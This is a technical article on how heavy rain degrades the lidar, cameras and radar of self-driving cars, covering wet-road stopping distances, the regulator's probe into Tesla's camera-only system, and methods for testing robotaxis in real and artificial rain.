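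Spray from other vehicles is probably worse for lidar than falling rain, because its drops hang close together behind a wheel and can produce a cluster of points that looks like a solid object. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compared two lidars on a drive through heavy rain. One produced scattered false points, so checking whether each point had similar neighbours identified the rainy scans. The same check generally failed on the other lidar, whose false points formed clusters.

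### Cameras

Smith and colleagues, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, pointed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets across a 250-metre field for two years. On 20 October 2022 a cloudburst crossed the site, peaking at 112 millimetres per hour, and several hours of lighter rain followed. The camera's images lost more fine detail as the cloudburst grew heavier. During the later rain, which stayed below 7 millimetres per hour, drops formed on the window of the camera's housing, and at times the image was less sharp than in the cloudburst.

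A drop on the window degrades a camera's image so much because it is so close to the lens. It covers a large patch of the scene and bends light from elsewhere into that patch. Where drops land is partly luck, so a camera can produce clear images in one shower and fail to show a pedestrian in the next.

Raindrops in the air between the camera and an object also scatter light into the lens. This lowers the contrast between, say, a dark coat and a dark road, and wiping the lens does not restore it. In the cloudburst Smith and colleagues studied, image detail improved as visibility rose towards 1,000 metres and levelled off beyond that. The heaviest rain fell before sunrise, so poor light caused some of the loss of detail.

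A wet road reflects headlights and traffic signals, and the glare can wash out the surrounding parts of a camera's image. Water also hides lane markings by covering the paint and stopping the glass beads in it from reflecting headlights back towards the car. The software may then lose the edge of its lane even when the camera shows every vehicle clearly.

### Radar

Engineers usually consider radar the best sensor in rain. Car radars work at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of roughly 4 millimetres. An average raindrop is about a millimetre across, so it reflects little of the radar wave, but it is more than a thousand times larger than the wavelength of a typical lidar. A single drop near the sensor therefore rarely hides a distant car from radar.

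Heavy rain still weakens the radar signal considerably. In the October cloudburst, which included some hail, the echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal power, and the target almost disappeared. Across the day, the echo lost about 0.16 decibels for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. At 25 millimetres per hour, that comes to 3.9 decibels, while the lidar formula gives 4.0 for the same distance. Radar therefore seems to have an advantage in rain more because single drops produce few false echoes than because its signal is stronger.

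Together, many raindrops produce clutter, which is a mass of weak echoes that the software has to separate from real objects. *A Sensor-Centric Survey* describes clutter as a short-range problem in intense rain. Pedestrians are the easiest objects to lose in it because they reflect far less than cars.

Radar can also lose signal when its cover is wet. Smith and colleagues tested a 77-gigahertz link, separate from their radar, between a transmitter and a receiver in weatherproof boxes. The link lost much more signal than the drops in the air could explain and took longer than the radar to recover, probably because the boxes were wet. A film of water on the plastic bumper or badge that often covers a car's radar could have the same effect.

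All three types of sensor took time to recover after the cloudburst ended, so a car can still sense poorly when a rain gauge reads zero. Rainfall measurements are also imprecise. Even with five instruments on one field, the uncertainty in the one-minute rainfall rate reached about 20 millimetres per hour. An operational design domain that ends at 20 millimetres per hour therefore needs a second limit, based on what the car's sensors can still detect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the vehicle will have to judge part of this for itself.

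### When combining sensors helps

Sensors of different types can compensate for one another's weaknesses. Suppose that in clear weather a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in one look out of 20, and a radar misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025 of looks, or one in 4,000. In a storm, the three rates might rise to 50, 40 and 20 per cent, which would raise the combined rate to 4 per cent, or one in 25. These invented figures show how a system can lose most of the benefit of three sensors without any of them failing outright.

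A storm also makes the sensors' misses less independent. If a lorry's spray covers the whole front of the car so that all three sensors miss the pedestrian in one look out of ten, the combined miss rate is at least 10 per cent. Improving one sensor's performance in ordinary rain will not bring the combined rate below that. Mounting the sensors apart, cleaning them separately or slowing down behind the lorry helps.

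The software also needs a rule for handling conflicting sensor readings. If the car brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle, false lidar points will cause needless braking. Requiring two sensors to agree means that a correct radar detection can be ignored because the camera is blurred. Needless braking is annoying and can cause a rear-end crash, but it is usually less dangerous than missing a real obstacle. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ended that inquiry because the hazard to drivers appeared low.

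Many systems give a degraded sensor less weight instead of ignoring it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that this can mask a failing sensor without identifying which one it is or what is wrong with it. A car with a blurred camera might drive normally using its lidar and radar, then reach a junction where only the camera can read the traffic light. *A Sensor-Centric Survey* recommends that the car continuously estimate each sensor's condition, including whether its cleaning system is working, and plan its driving accordingly.

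The reasons for using radar-based fusion are more certain than how much it helps in real heavy rain. In Safe2Drive's simulated storms, collisions surged with the camera-only model but not with the model that also used radar and lidar. The two models differed in more than their sensors, however, so the sensors may not account for the whole gap.

### Cleaning the lens and filtering out the rain

Clearing raindrops off a camera lens can greatly improve pedestrian detection. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) fitted a research car with an air jet that blows drops off its camera, using parts that cost less than 100 euros. A small pedestrian-detection program run on the images found the pedestrian in 100 per cent of frames with a dry lens, 8.3 per cent in rain without the jet, and 41.6 per cent in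 rain with the jet on.

The jet increased the detection rate fivefold, but the program still missed the pedestrian in more than half of the frames. The test was also small, with 100 seconds of video for each condition. The rainfall intensity was not reported and may have differed between the two wet recordings. The results support fitting a cleaner to a car's cameras, but they don't show how well a commercial robotaxi would detect pedestrians in rain.

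*Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* lists other remedies, including water-repellent coatings, heated lenses and software that removes rain from the image. Coatings wear off. Software can sharpen a blurred patch, but it can only estimate what a drop has hidden completely, and that estimate is a poor basis for deciding that the road is empty.

The simplest lidar filter deletes points that have no close neighbours. This removes scattered raindrops but leaves clustered spray in place. It can also delete a distant pedestrian who returns only two or three points. Another filter keeps only objects that appear in several scans in a row. At ten scans a second, waiting for a third scan takes 0.2 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres in that time.

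Learned filters are meant to avoid these trade-offs. Kilic and colleagues added simulated rain to dry lidar scans from Waymo's public data and retrained object detectors on them, which made the detectors more accurate on real rainy scenes. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) trains one network to both detect objects and remove weather noise, and datasets such as *REHEARSE-3D* provide lidar scans in artificial rain for such work. A learned filter can remove a false point caused by a raindrop, but if the drop's echo was recorded instead of a pedestrian's, the pedestrian's point is missing from the scan.

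### Wet roads and stopping distance

The second half of the problem is grip. A tyre's friction coefficient, μ, is the largest horizontal force it can exert on the road divided by the weight it carries. The hardest possible braking on a level road is μg, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay of t seconds before its brakes bite, therefore needs this distance to stop:

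d = vt + v² / (2μg)

At 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), a car travels 6.7 metres during a 0.5-second delay before braking. If we assume a friction coefficient of 0.7 for a dry road, braking takes another 13.1 metres, for a total of about 20. If we assume 0.4 for a wet road, braking takes 22.9 metres, for a total of about 30. At the point where the car would have stopped on the dry road, it is still moving at nearly 20 mph on the wet one, which could seriously injure a pedestrian.

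Braking and steering also use the same grip. At 30 mph, a car needs 2.2 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration to follow a bend with a radius of 80 metres. The wet road allows 3.9 in total. Because braking and cornering forces act at right angles, Pythagoras gives the amount left for braking as √(3.9² − 2.2²) ≈ 3.2. If the car brakes harder than that, it will start to slide out of its lane.

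These calculations assume that the software has the right value of μ, which is difficult to get in time. A car can estimate friction from the slip of its wheels, but that only describes the surface it has already reached. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI model to label the road as dry, wet or snowy from the front camera's image. The controller then limits speed, braking and steering to suit both the grip and the visibility. It completed every trial in simulation, and did worse when it adjusted for only one of the two.

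The approach is promising, but it relies on camera images, which rain may already have blurred. The model updates its labels every two seconds, and a car at 30 mph covers 27 metres in that time. The label "wet" also covers both a damp road with good grip and one where the tyres are about to lose contact.

That loss of contact is aquaplaning. A rolling tyre has to push water out through its tread. If there is too much water or the tyre is moving too fast, a wedge of water builds up in front of the tyre and lifts it off the road. Braking and steering then have almost no effect until the car slows down. Worn tread and low tyre pressure also make aquaplaning more likely. It is mainly a danger on fast roads, so testing a car on city streets in heavy rain doesn't show whether it can drive on a freeway in the same rain. Water deep enough to stop a car is a separate hazard.

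### The highest safe speed for a given detection range

A car should be able to stop within the distance at which it can reliably detect a hazard. If that distance is d and the braking rate is a = μg, solving the stopping equation for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the same half-second delay as before, the limits are:

| Detection range | Dry road (μ = 0.7) | Wet road (μ = 0.4) |
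|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 30 mph | 24 mph |
| 30 m | 38 mph | 30 mph |
| 50 m | 51 mph | 40 mph |
| 100 m | 76 mph | 58 mph |

Smith and colleagues give the example of a camera whose range drops from 100 metres to 20 in heavy rain. On a dry road, the shorter range would reduce the safe speed from 76 mph to 30. A wet road would reduce it further, to 24 mph. The larger danger is that the software doesn't register the loss of range and treats the road beyond 20 metres as empty because it detects nothing there.

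The range in the formula has to be the distance at which the car can reliably detect the hardest-to-see object it must avoid, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes. A lidar's rated range for a test plate is a poor substitute. By the earlier estimate, a clean lidar in a 100-millimetre cloudburst still has a range of 110 metres, enough for about 60 mph on the wet road. In a city, blurred cameras, false returns and poor grip are therefore more likely than weak lidar echoes to limit the car's safe speed.

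The table also assumes that the hazard is standing still. If another vehicle is approaching on a single-lane road, both stopping distances have to fit into the gap between them, so each car can use only about half of the range. Detecting pedestrians at 100 metres in open view also does not help if one steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. A car travelling at 30 mph cannot stop in that distance even on a dry road, so a careful driver would already have slowed down beside the parked vehicles.

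### The dispute over camera-only cars

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* gives the two main reasons Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has offered for relying on cameras without lidar or radar. He argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be able to do the same. He also says Tesla's vision software became so good that radar added more noise than information. Cost is another consideration, since lidar is more expensive than cameras.

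People drive using their eyes, so driving by vision is possible, but that doesn't mean a particular set of cameras is good enough. A driver looks through a large windscreen with wipers and can move their head to see around a drop, whereas a drop on a small lens may hide a whole pedestrian. People also crash more often in rain, so a car that sees as well as they do could have some of the same limitations.

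Musk's point about noise is stronger. An old, low-resolution radar may register a bridge or a drain cover as an obstacle, and software that relies on it will brake without cause. A camera-only developer can also argue that a car with blinded cameras has to stop even if it has other sensors, because radar can't read a traffic light or a painted line. But radar can help the car avoid the vehicle in front while it is stopping. A radar echo where the camera shows an empty road is also a useful sign that the camera may be failing.

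Jalopnik overstates its case when it claims that the poor visibility that troubles Tesla's cameras has little effect on radar or lidar. That may be true of radar in sun glare, but Haider and colleagues found that fog degraded their lidar more than rain did, and radar lost 99 per cent of its signal in the British cloudburst. The evidence above still supports adding radar for heavy rain, because it fails differently from a camera. Drops on a window blurred the camera in rain of less than 7 millimetres per hour, when the radar had lost little of its signal. A more direct test would be to drive the same car through the same rain with its radar on and off.

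Musk may have accepted part of this. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, which relays a report by the American site Electrek, he wrote in private messages that combining high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no radar good enough was available at the time. The 快科技 article also says he overruled Tesla engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

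### The US investigation into Tesla

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after a Model Y using it struck and killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system in the cars under investigation, and TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes that drivers must remain in control at all times. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that often comes before a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

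NHTSA's main concern is whether FSD detects that its cameras are failing. Tesla says the system should detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. In each crash, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla released an improved warning system after the fatal crash, but an analysis found that it would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* adds that NHTSA suspects there were other crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

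The investigation was still open in July 2026. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with a deadline of 12 August and fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond, 快科技 reports. One request covers an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and related messages, test records and data. The agency believes this material may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of driving by camera alone. It is also looking into a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

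This evidence doesn't show how a Tesla drives in heavy rain, because the reported conditions were sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Nor can a crash rate be calculated from nine crashes without knowing the miles driven. Each crash also depended partly on how the human who was supposed to be watching the road responded. The fault that NHTSA describes would still matter in a downpour, when drops on a lens can blur the image within minutes. It would matter even more in a Cybercab, where no passenger could take over if a warning came.

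## Testing perception and driving in rain

A sensible test programme for self-driving cars works up to heavy natural rain in stages, because storms cannot be scheduled and a car that cannot cope may hurt someone. The testers first define the rain that the car should handle, test its sensors, and check that its software detects people and vehicles. They then drive the whole car on a track under artificial rain, and finally in natural rain with a safety driver.

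### Defining the rain

The testers use the company's claim and the city's weather records to choose the range of rainfall intensity to cover. They also need to choose an averaging period. Rain that totals 20 millimetres in an hour may include five minutes at 100 millimetres per hour, with the rest at about 13. An hourly average doesn't show that burst, which may be the part of the storm that blinds a camera. One-minute readings do show it, but they are less precise.

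A company fails this step if it cannot give an upper limit for rain, or if the city has storms above that limit and the company has no plan for them. Passing gives the later tests a target but shows nothing about the car.

Even a precise rate in millimetres per hour does not fix the test, because it measures how much water reaches the ground. A laser beam or a camera is affected by the drops in the air. If all the drops have diameter D and fall at speed v, their combined cross-section in a cubic metre of air is:

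A = 1.5 × r / (D × v)

Here r is the rainfall intensity in metres per second. A natural drop 1 millimetre across falls at about 4 metres per second, and a 2-millimetre drop at about 6.5. At the same rainfall intensity, the smaller drops therefore block more than three times as much light. A drop from a nozzle a few metres above the road may not have reached its natural speed. If drops fall at half that speed, there are twice as many in the air for the same gauge reading.

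Wind and the car's movement determine how much water lands on the sensors. On a parked car in still air, an upright sensor window stays almost dry because the drops fall past it. At 30 mph, in rain falling at 20 millimetres per hour in 2-millimetre drops, five or six drops a second would hit a window of 20 square centimetres if the airflow deflected none of them. A test with a parked car can therefore miss the effect of water on the window, which blurred the camera even in light rain in the British field measurements. A sprinkler test in an empty lane also lacks spray from traffic, and a daytime test lacks headlights reflecting off the wet road.

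The distance lidar travels through rain also affects how much its echo weakens. By the formula that Kilic and colleagues quote, rain of 50 millimetres per hour in a 30-metre chamber weakens an echo by about 1.1 decibels, as much as rain of only 8 millimetres per hour would over 100 metres of open road. Turning up the sprinklers can make up for a short chamber, but it puts far too many drops close to the sensor, where they cause most of the false points.

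### Converting a sprinkler setting into natural rain

Test facilities usually describe their rain by the equipment setting, which can differ considerably from the rain a car is actually tested in. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from ROADVIEW, a European research project on driving in bad weather. At CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At a platform run by the French public agency Cerema, settings of 17, 50, 101 and 175 produced about 19, 39, 83 and 139.

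A higher rainfall setting does not always make conditions harder for a sensor. In one experiment at Cerema, a lidar detected fewer points on its target as the setting rose from 20 millimetres per hour, then regained some at 120. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops.

Xia and colleagues propose describing artificial rain by the natural rain it most resembles. They worked in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, under three nozzles, with the equipment set to "drizzle". They took readings at 45 points, five across and nine along, with a disdrometer, which measures the size and speed of each drop passing through a laser beam. Each reading gave the rainfall intensity and a table of drop counts by size and speed, with 32 classes of each. They compared these readings with more than 10,000 one-minute readings of natural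 rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China.

The conversion has four steps:

1. For each point, find natural readings of nearly the same intensity (within 10 per cent, or 0.1 millimetres per hour if that is larger) and average the drop tables of the closest ones.
2. Score how closely the artificial table matches the natural one. The score uses a formula for comparing images, with deductions for drops whose combination of size and speed does not occur in the natural rain. This gives a realism score, w, with higher values for more natural rain.
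3. Take a line of points along the lane, as a car would drive it, and average the intensities R, giving more weight to the realistic points: R_eq = Σ(wᵢRᵢ) / Σwᵢ.
4. Calculate the standard error of that average. Widen it if the realism is low, or if a lidar's view of a dummy 20 metres away differs from its view in natural rain of the same intensity.

Suppose a line has one point at 10 millimetres per hour with a realism of 0.6 and another at 20 with a realism of 0.2. The plain average is 15, but the equivalent rainfall is (6 + 4) / 0.8 = 12.5.

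The natural lidar readings for the fourth step came from RainSense, a set of 728 recordings in measured rain. The results for six lines along the lane were:

| Line | Plain average (mm per hour) | Equivalent natural rainfall (mm per hour) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
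| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

Xia and colleagues recommend lines IV and VI. The artificial rain generally contained too many small, slow drops. Lines II and III, nearer the centre of the spray, had the heaviest rain and the drops least like those in natural rain. Line V had the most natural-looking drop mix, but the lidar registered more points on the dummy there than in comparable natural rain.

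Lines IV and V are about half a metre apart, but line V received little more than half as much rain as line IV. A car is wider than that, so sensors on its left and right sides could be in different conditions during the same run. The "drizzle" setting also produced rain much heavier than drizzle.

The published uncertainty band of ±0.31 for line IV applies to the average rain along the line, and it looks too narrow. Rain at individual points varied with a standard deviation of about 1.9 millimetres per hour, and nine independent points with that much variation would give a standard error of about 0.6. The rain on line VI was interpolated from the two neighbouring lines, not measured separately.

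Lines IV and VI also did best on ordinary measures of evenness, so the new method did not change the choice of line. Its main contribution is the conversion to natural rain, which lets testers compare results from different facilities. So far it covers only one setting in one facility, and none of the natural readings exceeds 20 millimetres per hour. Testers cannot yet convert a 50-millimetre setting because that requires readings from many natural cloudbursts, which take much longer to collect.

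### Testing the sensors

Once testers have defined and measured the rain, they can point the sensors at plates and dummies at known distances. They record a dry baseline, turn on the rain and repeat the measurements. For a lidar, they count how many pulses aimed at a plate return a correct point, and how many false points appear elsewhere. For a camera, they measure contrast and sharpness, and for a radar, the strength of the echo. They should keep recording after the rain stops to see how long each sensor takes to recover. They also need to measure the rain throughout, and Aksoy (2025) lists buckets, a disdrometer and a wind gauge as ROADVIEW's tools for this.

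Cerema's platform in Clermont-Ferrand is among the best-known sites for this work. PRISSMA, a French research project on testing automated vehicles, describes it as a static enclosure with carefully measured rain and fog. According to Cerema, operators can control the visibility and drop size of the fog, but only the intensity of the rain. Some of the instruments are portable, so researchers can also measure natural rain. Cerema has since built a larger facility, PAVIN Extreme Weather, with a stable temperature and even lighting, and scheduled its opening for 3 October 2024.

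No single site seems to meet every testing need. ROADVIEW recorded data at both Cerema and CARISSMA because Cerema can produce heavier rain than CARISSMA, but only at shorter distances. Jtown, a test site in Japan, can produce rain at 30, 50 and 80 millimetres per hour.

A sensor set fails this step if its range in the specified rain is shorter than the distance the car needs to stop. At 30 mph on a wet road, that distance is about 30 metres, as calculated earlier. If neither the lidar nor the camera detects a dark plate at 30 metres in rain of 20 millimetres per hour, the company has no basis for claiming that the car can drive safely at 30 mph in that rain. A pass shows only that useful data reach the software.

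There is still no international standard for these tests. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now lists a test method for lidar as a final draft at the approval stage, but its range test is for clear air. The January draft, *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026), specifies visibility of more than 20 kilometres and relative humidity of 25 to 75 per cent. It defines the probability of detection as the number of valid points divided by the number that should have hit the target. But it leaves blank the probability at which a tester should read off the range, so two makers can quote ranges for different detection rates.

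An earlier standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Sensors for automated driving under adverse weather conditions* (2024), covers mist and rain, but only to assess how well a cleaning system clears the front of a sensor. It does not test what the sensor detects afterwards.

ISO began work on both parts of the missing standard, *Road vehicles- Perception sensor under adverse weather conditions* (2026), on 18 August 2026. The first part will define bad weather and explain how to measure it, and the second will set performance tests for rain and fog. In its proposal for the first part, ISO acknowledges that makers and test sites use their own methods and so cannot compare sensors effectively. Until the standard is finished, a company that reports a sensor test in rain should publish its rain measurements with the result.

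### Testing object detection

A lidar may return 40 correct points from a pedestrian, but the software may still fail to recognise a person. To test recognition, a tester needs to know where the pedestrian is at every moment and compare that with the software's output.

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues show how to do this on a test track in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has added tests of driver assistance under more varied conditions for 2026. Satellite positioning gave the true distance between the test car and its target to within 2 centimetres. Perez and colleagues matched each detection to the target, discarded those too far from its true position, and calculated the detection rate, which is the share of the sensor's outputs that include the target, in bands of 10 metres.

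In tests run in dry conditions, the camera's detection rate fell sharply in the dark, while the radar's barely changed. A rain test should therefore include darkness, when a camera probably has the smallest margin for error. Euro NCAP often accepts data from public roads as evidence of performance in rain, which makes it harder to compare two cars in the same rain.

The same method would give a detection rate for each 10-metre band with and without rain. A tester might fail the software if it detects a pedestrian in fewer than 99 per cent of outputs in any band within the car's stopping distance, or if it misses the same pedestrian continuously for half a second. The second condition is useful because consecutive misses are more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones.

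Using a dummy limits what this test can show. Software learns to recognise real people, and Perez and colleagues warn that it may not recognise a standard dummy once a tester changes the dummy's appearance. If the software misses a dummy in a wet raincoat, the cause may therefore be the dummy rather than the rain. Detection tests also don't show what the car would do after a correct detection.

### Recorded, added and simulated rain

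Track tests cover few scenes, so developers also test their software on data. They can use recordings made in real rain, add artificial rain to dry-weather recordings, or build the whole scene in a simulator.

Recordings made in rain capture its actual effects on sensors, including effects that nobody has thought to model. But few public datasets give the rainfall intensity. To help fill that gap, Fadl, Behret and Palme recorded camera and lidar data in measured rain and fog at CARISSMA's indoor hall. A recording also doesn't change in response to the software, so if the software would have braked earlier than the recorded car did, the next frame still shows the view from the recorded car.

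Adding artificial rain to a recording made in dry weather lets a tester compare the same scene with and without rain, so any difference in the result comes from the rain. But the artificial rain has only the effects its designers included. In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions also change what happens next, so a tester can see whether late detection leads to a collision. A developer can run thousands of these simulations overnight, but how useful they are for testing in rain depends on how the simulator models the effect of rain on each sensor.

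Bad weather in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, mainly affects the camera images, according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026). The simulated lidar measures distances along straight lines with no scattering, and the simulated radar does not interact with raindrops. A car that relies on lidar or radar can therefore drive through a CARLA storm with readings that the rain has not degraded.

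Yazgan and colleagues added simulated rain to the lidar data using LISA, a model by Kilic and colleagues, at 12 millimetres per hour for light rain and 40 for heavy rain. They left the radar data unchanged because they knew of no validated model of how rain degrades it and thought an invented one would be speculative. They then tested detectors that share data among up to five vehicles and had been trained only on clear-weather data.

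The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more vehicles with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes share at least half of the area they cover together. The scores are for light traffic.

| Sensors | Clear | Light rain | Heavy rain | Fog | Fog and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera | 67.4 | 64.4 | 65.3 | 33.0 | 28.1 |
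| Radar and camera | 64.8 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| Lidar only | 69.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 33.6 |
| Lidar and radar | 74.8 | 73.8 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 63.1 |

(The two rows with radar are for the versions that use its speed measurements to pick out moving objects.)

Heavy rain lowered the lidar-only detector's score by six points and the others' by about two at most, while fog roughly halved the scores of both detectors without radar. These results may understate the effect of rain of 40 millimetres per hour, because the lidar model simulates drops in the air but not water on the sensor's window or spray from a lorry. The radar and camera system's scores also stayed steady partly because the test did not degrade its radar data. According to the British field measurements, rain of 40 millimetres per hour would reduce a radar's echo from 175 metres away to less than a quarter of its strength.

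Yazgan and colleagues openly state that they did not simulate the effect of rain on radar, and that choice is defensible. But a developer who wants to rely on such results for heavy rain should run the simulation twice, once with perfect radar and once with the radar echo weakened by the measured amount. If the car passes only with perfect radar, the simulation has not shown whether it can cope with heavy rain.

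Their check on real data does not settle the question either, because it used recordings from trucks in fog. The lidar-only detector scored higher in fog (25.8) than in clear or overcast weather (17.7). Yazgan and colleagues attribute this to the foggy scenes all being on highways, where fewer objects block the view. Comparisons of rainy and dry recordings can go wrong in the same way unless the roads and traffic are similar.

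One way to check a simulator is to reproduce a real test chamber in it and compare the results. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* does this for Cerema's platform, using a pedestrian detector's performance for the comparison, but only in fog. A similar test in rain would show whether the detector misses the same pedestrians in the real and simulated chambers.

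### Judging what the sensors can no longer see

When rain hides part of the scene, the car also has to recognise that its view is incomplete and act accordingly. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in AI models that answer questions about images. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions based on about 1,300 real scenes, recorded with camera, lidar and radar in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. Some questions ask how well each sensor could observe an object, and others ask which object is risky, which action is suitable and whether a proposed path is safe.

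Most models were good at choosing a cautious action and much worse at explaining where the danger was.

| Model | Cautious action | Identifying the risk | Judging a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (a driving model) | 99.6% | 56.8% | 42.5% |

A model that outputs "slow down" whenever the picture looks murky can score well in the first column without identifying what is in the scene. A car using this model might brake for every reflection and still steer towards the hidden cyclist. A rain test should therefore include empty roads, where the right action is to keep driving.

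Rain affected the models differently. On questions about what each sensor could observe, Gemini's score fell from 56.2 per cent in normal weather to 52.1 in rain, while the score of ReCogDrive, another driving model, rose from 33.8 to 37.6. Gemini helped to refine the questions, which may have favoured it, although human annotators checked them. Newer models may do better than those in the table. Yan and colleagues do not claim that correct answers amount to safe driving, and their test is not closed-loop, so a wrong answer cannot cause a crash.

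### Driving on a wet track

On a track, testers can check whether the car detects a hazard, brakes in time and stays in its lane. One suitable site is the Digitrans proving ground in Austria, whose outdoor rain plant wets 600 square metres, according to *The Rain Test Domain*. The plant opened in late 2022, and the first team to use it made around 306 sensor assessments in daylight and at night, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

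A wet area of 600 square metres allows only a short test. If the strip is 6 metres wide, it is 100 metres long, and a car at 30 mph crosses it in about seven and a half seconds. The car also arrives with dry sensor windows. Testers should therefore wet the car thoroughly before each run and place the hazard near the far end of the strip. They should also measure the surface's grip on the day, because a car would brake better on a rough track than on a worn city street.

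In each run, testers record how far the car is from the hazard when the software first detects it and when the brakes start to act, how hard the car brakes, and how close it comes to the hazard. If the car hits a dummy, testers can use these figures to help work out why. Late detection suggests a problem with the sensors or perception, while early detection followed by a long slide suggests that the software overestimated the grip.

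The car fails a run if it touches the dummy, leaves its lane, needs a human to take over, or brakes hard on an empty road. Each test needs a dry version, because a car that also hits the dummy on a dry track has a problem that rain did not cause.

A car that passes every run has still faced only the hazards the testers staged. Dummies follow fixed paths, whereas a person in a downpour may run with their head down or step around a puddle. A few seconds under sprinklers also cannot reproduce the buildup of water and dirt on the sensors during an hour of rain.

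### Driving in natural rain

The last step is to drive the intended streets in natural rain with a safety driver. A rain sensor on the car, or the matching with gauges and weather radar described earlier, can give the rainfall intensity for each minute of the drive. The main measurements are takeovers, hard braking, lane departures and detection distances, grouped by rainfall intensity. The company should set the rules for takeovers in advance, because otherwise a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one and make the car look worse.

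If the driver has to take over to avoid a collision, that counts as a failure. Engineers can replay the event in a closed-loop simulation to estimate what would have happened without the driver, but the estimate is only as reliable as the simulated sensors. A detection distance shorter than the stopping distance should also count as a failure, even if nobody was in the car's path during the test.

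Heavy rain is too rare for road testing to replace track testing. Suppose a city has ten hours a year of rain above 20 millimetres per hour, and ten test cars are on the road for half of that time. At an average of 12 mph, they would cover a combined 600 miles a year. By the rule of three, even if they had no failures over that distance, the result would be consistent with one failure every 200 miles. Natural rain is more useful for checking the track results, because the cars can record detection distances on every trip. If a car detects pedestrians at 60 metres under sprinklers but at 40 in natural rain of the same intensity, the track test was too easy.

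### A sample test matrix for London

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi can drive on London streets with 20 and 30 mph limits in rain of up to 20 millimetres per hour. Testers could combine four rainfall bands, day and night, two speeds, and four scenarios (a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or no other road user), which makes 64 combinations. Sixty ten-minute runs of each would take 640 hours. The smaller matrix below focuses on the harder cases and would take about 80 hours. Its figures are illustrative.

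| Rainfall (mm per hour) | Light | Speed | Road user | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Night | 30 mph | Pedestrian in dark clothes walks out 40 m ahead | Stops at least 2 m short |
| 2 to 10 | Night | 20 mph | Pedestrian steps out between parked cars 20 m ahead | Stops without contact |
| 10 to 20 | Day | 30 mph | Pedestrian in dark clothes walks out 40 m ahead | Stops at least 2 m short and stays in lane |
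| 10 to 20 | Night | 30 mph | Pedestrian in dark clothes walks out 40 m ahead | Stops at least 2 m short and stays in lane |
| 10 to 20 | Night | 20 mph | Cyclist without a rear light, riding ahead at 10 mph | Stays at least 5 m behind, or passes with 1.5 m to spare |
| 10 to 20 | Day | 30 mph | Van ahead throws up spray, then brakes to a stop | Stops without contact |
| 10 to 20 | Night | 30 mph | Nobody; the wet road reflects headlights | Does not stop or brake harder than 2 m/s² |
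| Over 20 | Day and night | 30 mph at the start | Nobody | Ends the trip and parks clear of traffic within two minutes |

The pedestrian tests are demanding but possible. Under the earlier assumptions, a car on a wet road needs about 30 metres to stop from 30 mph and 15 metres from 20 mph. In both cases, it can lose roughly another 0.6 seconds to late detection and still pass. Competent and careful human drivers should drive the same course in the same rain, because a test that most of them fail would reveal little about the software.

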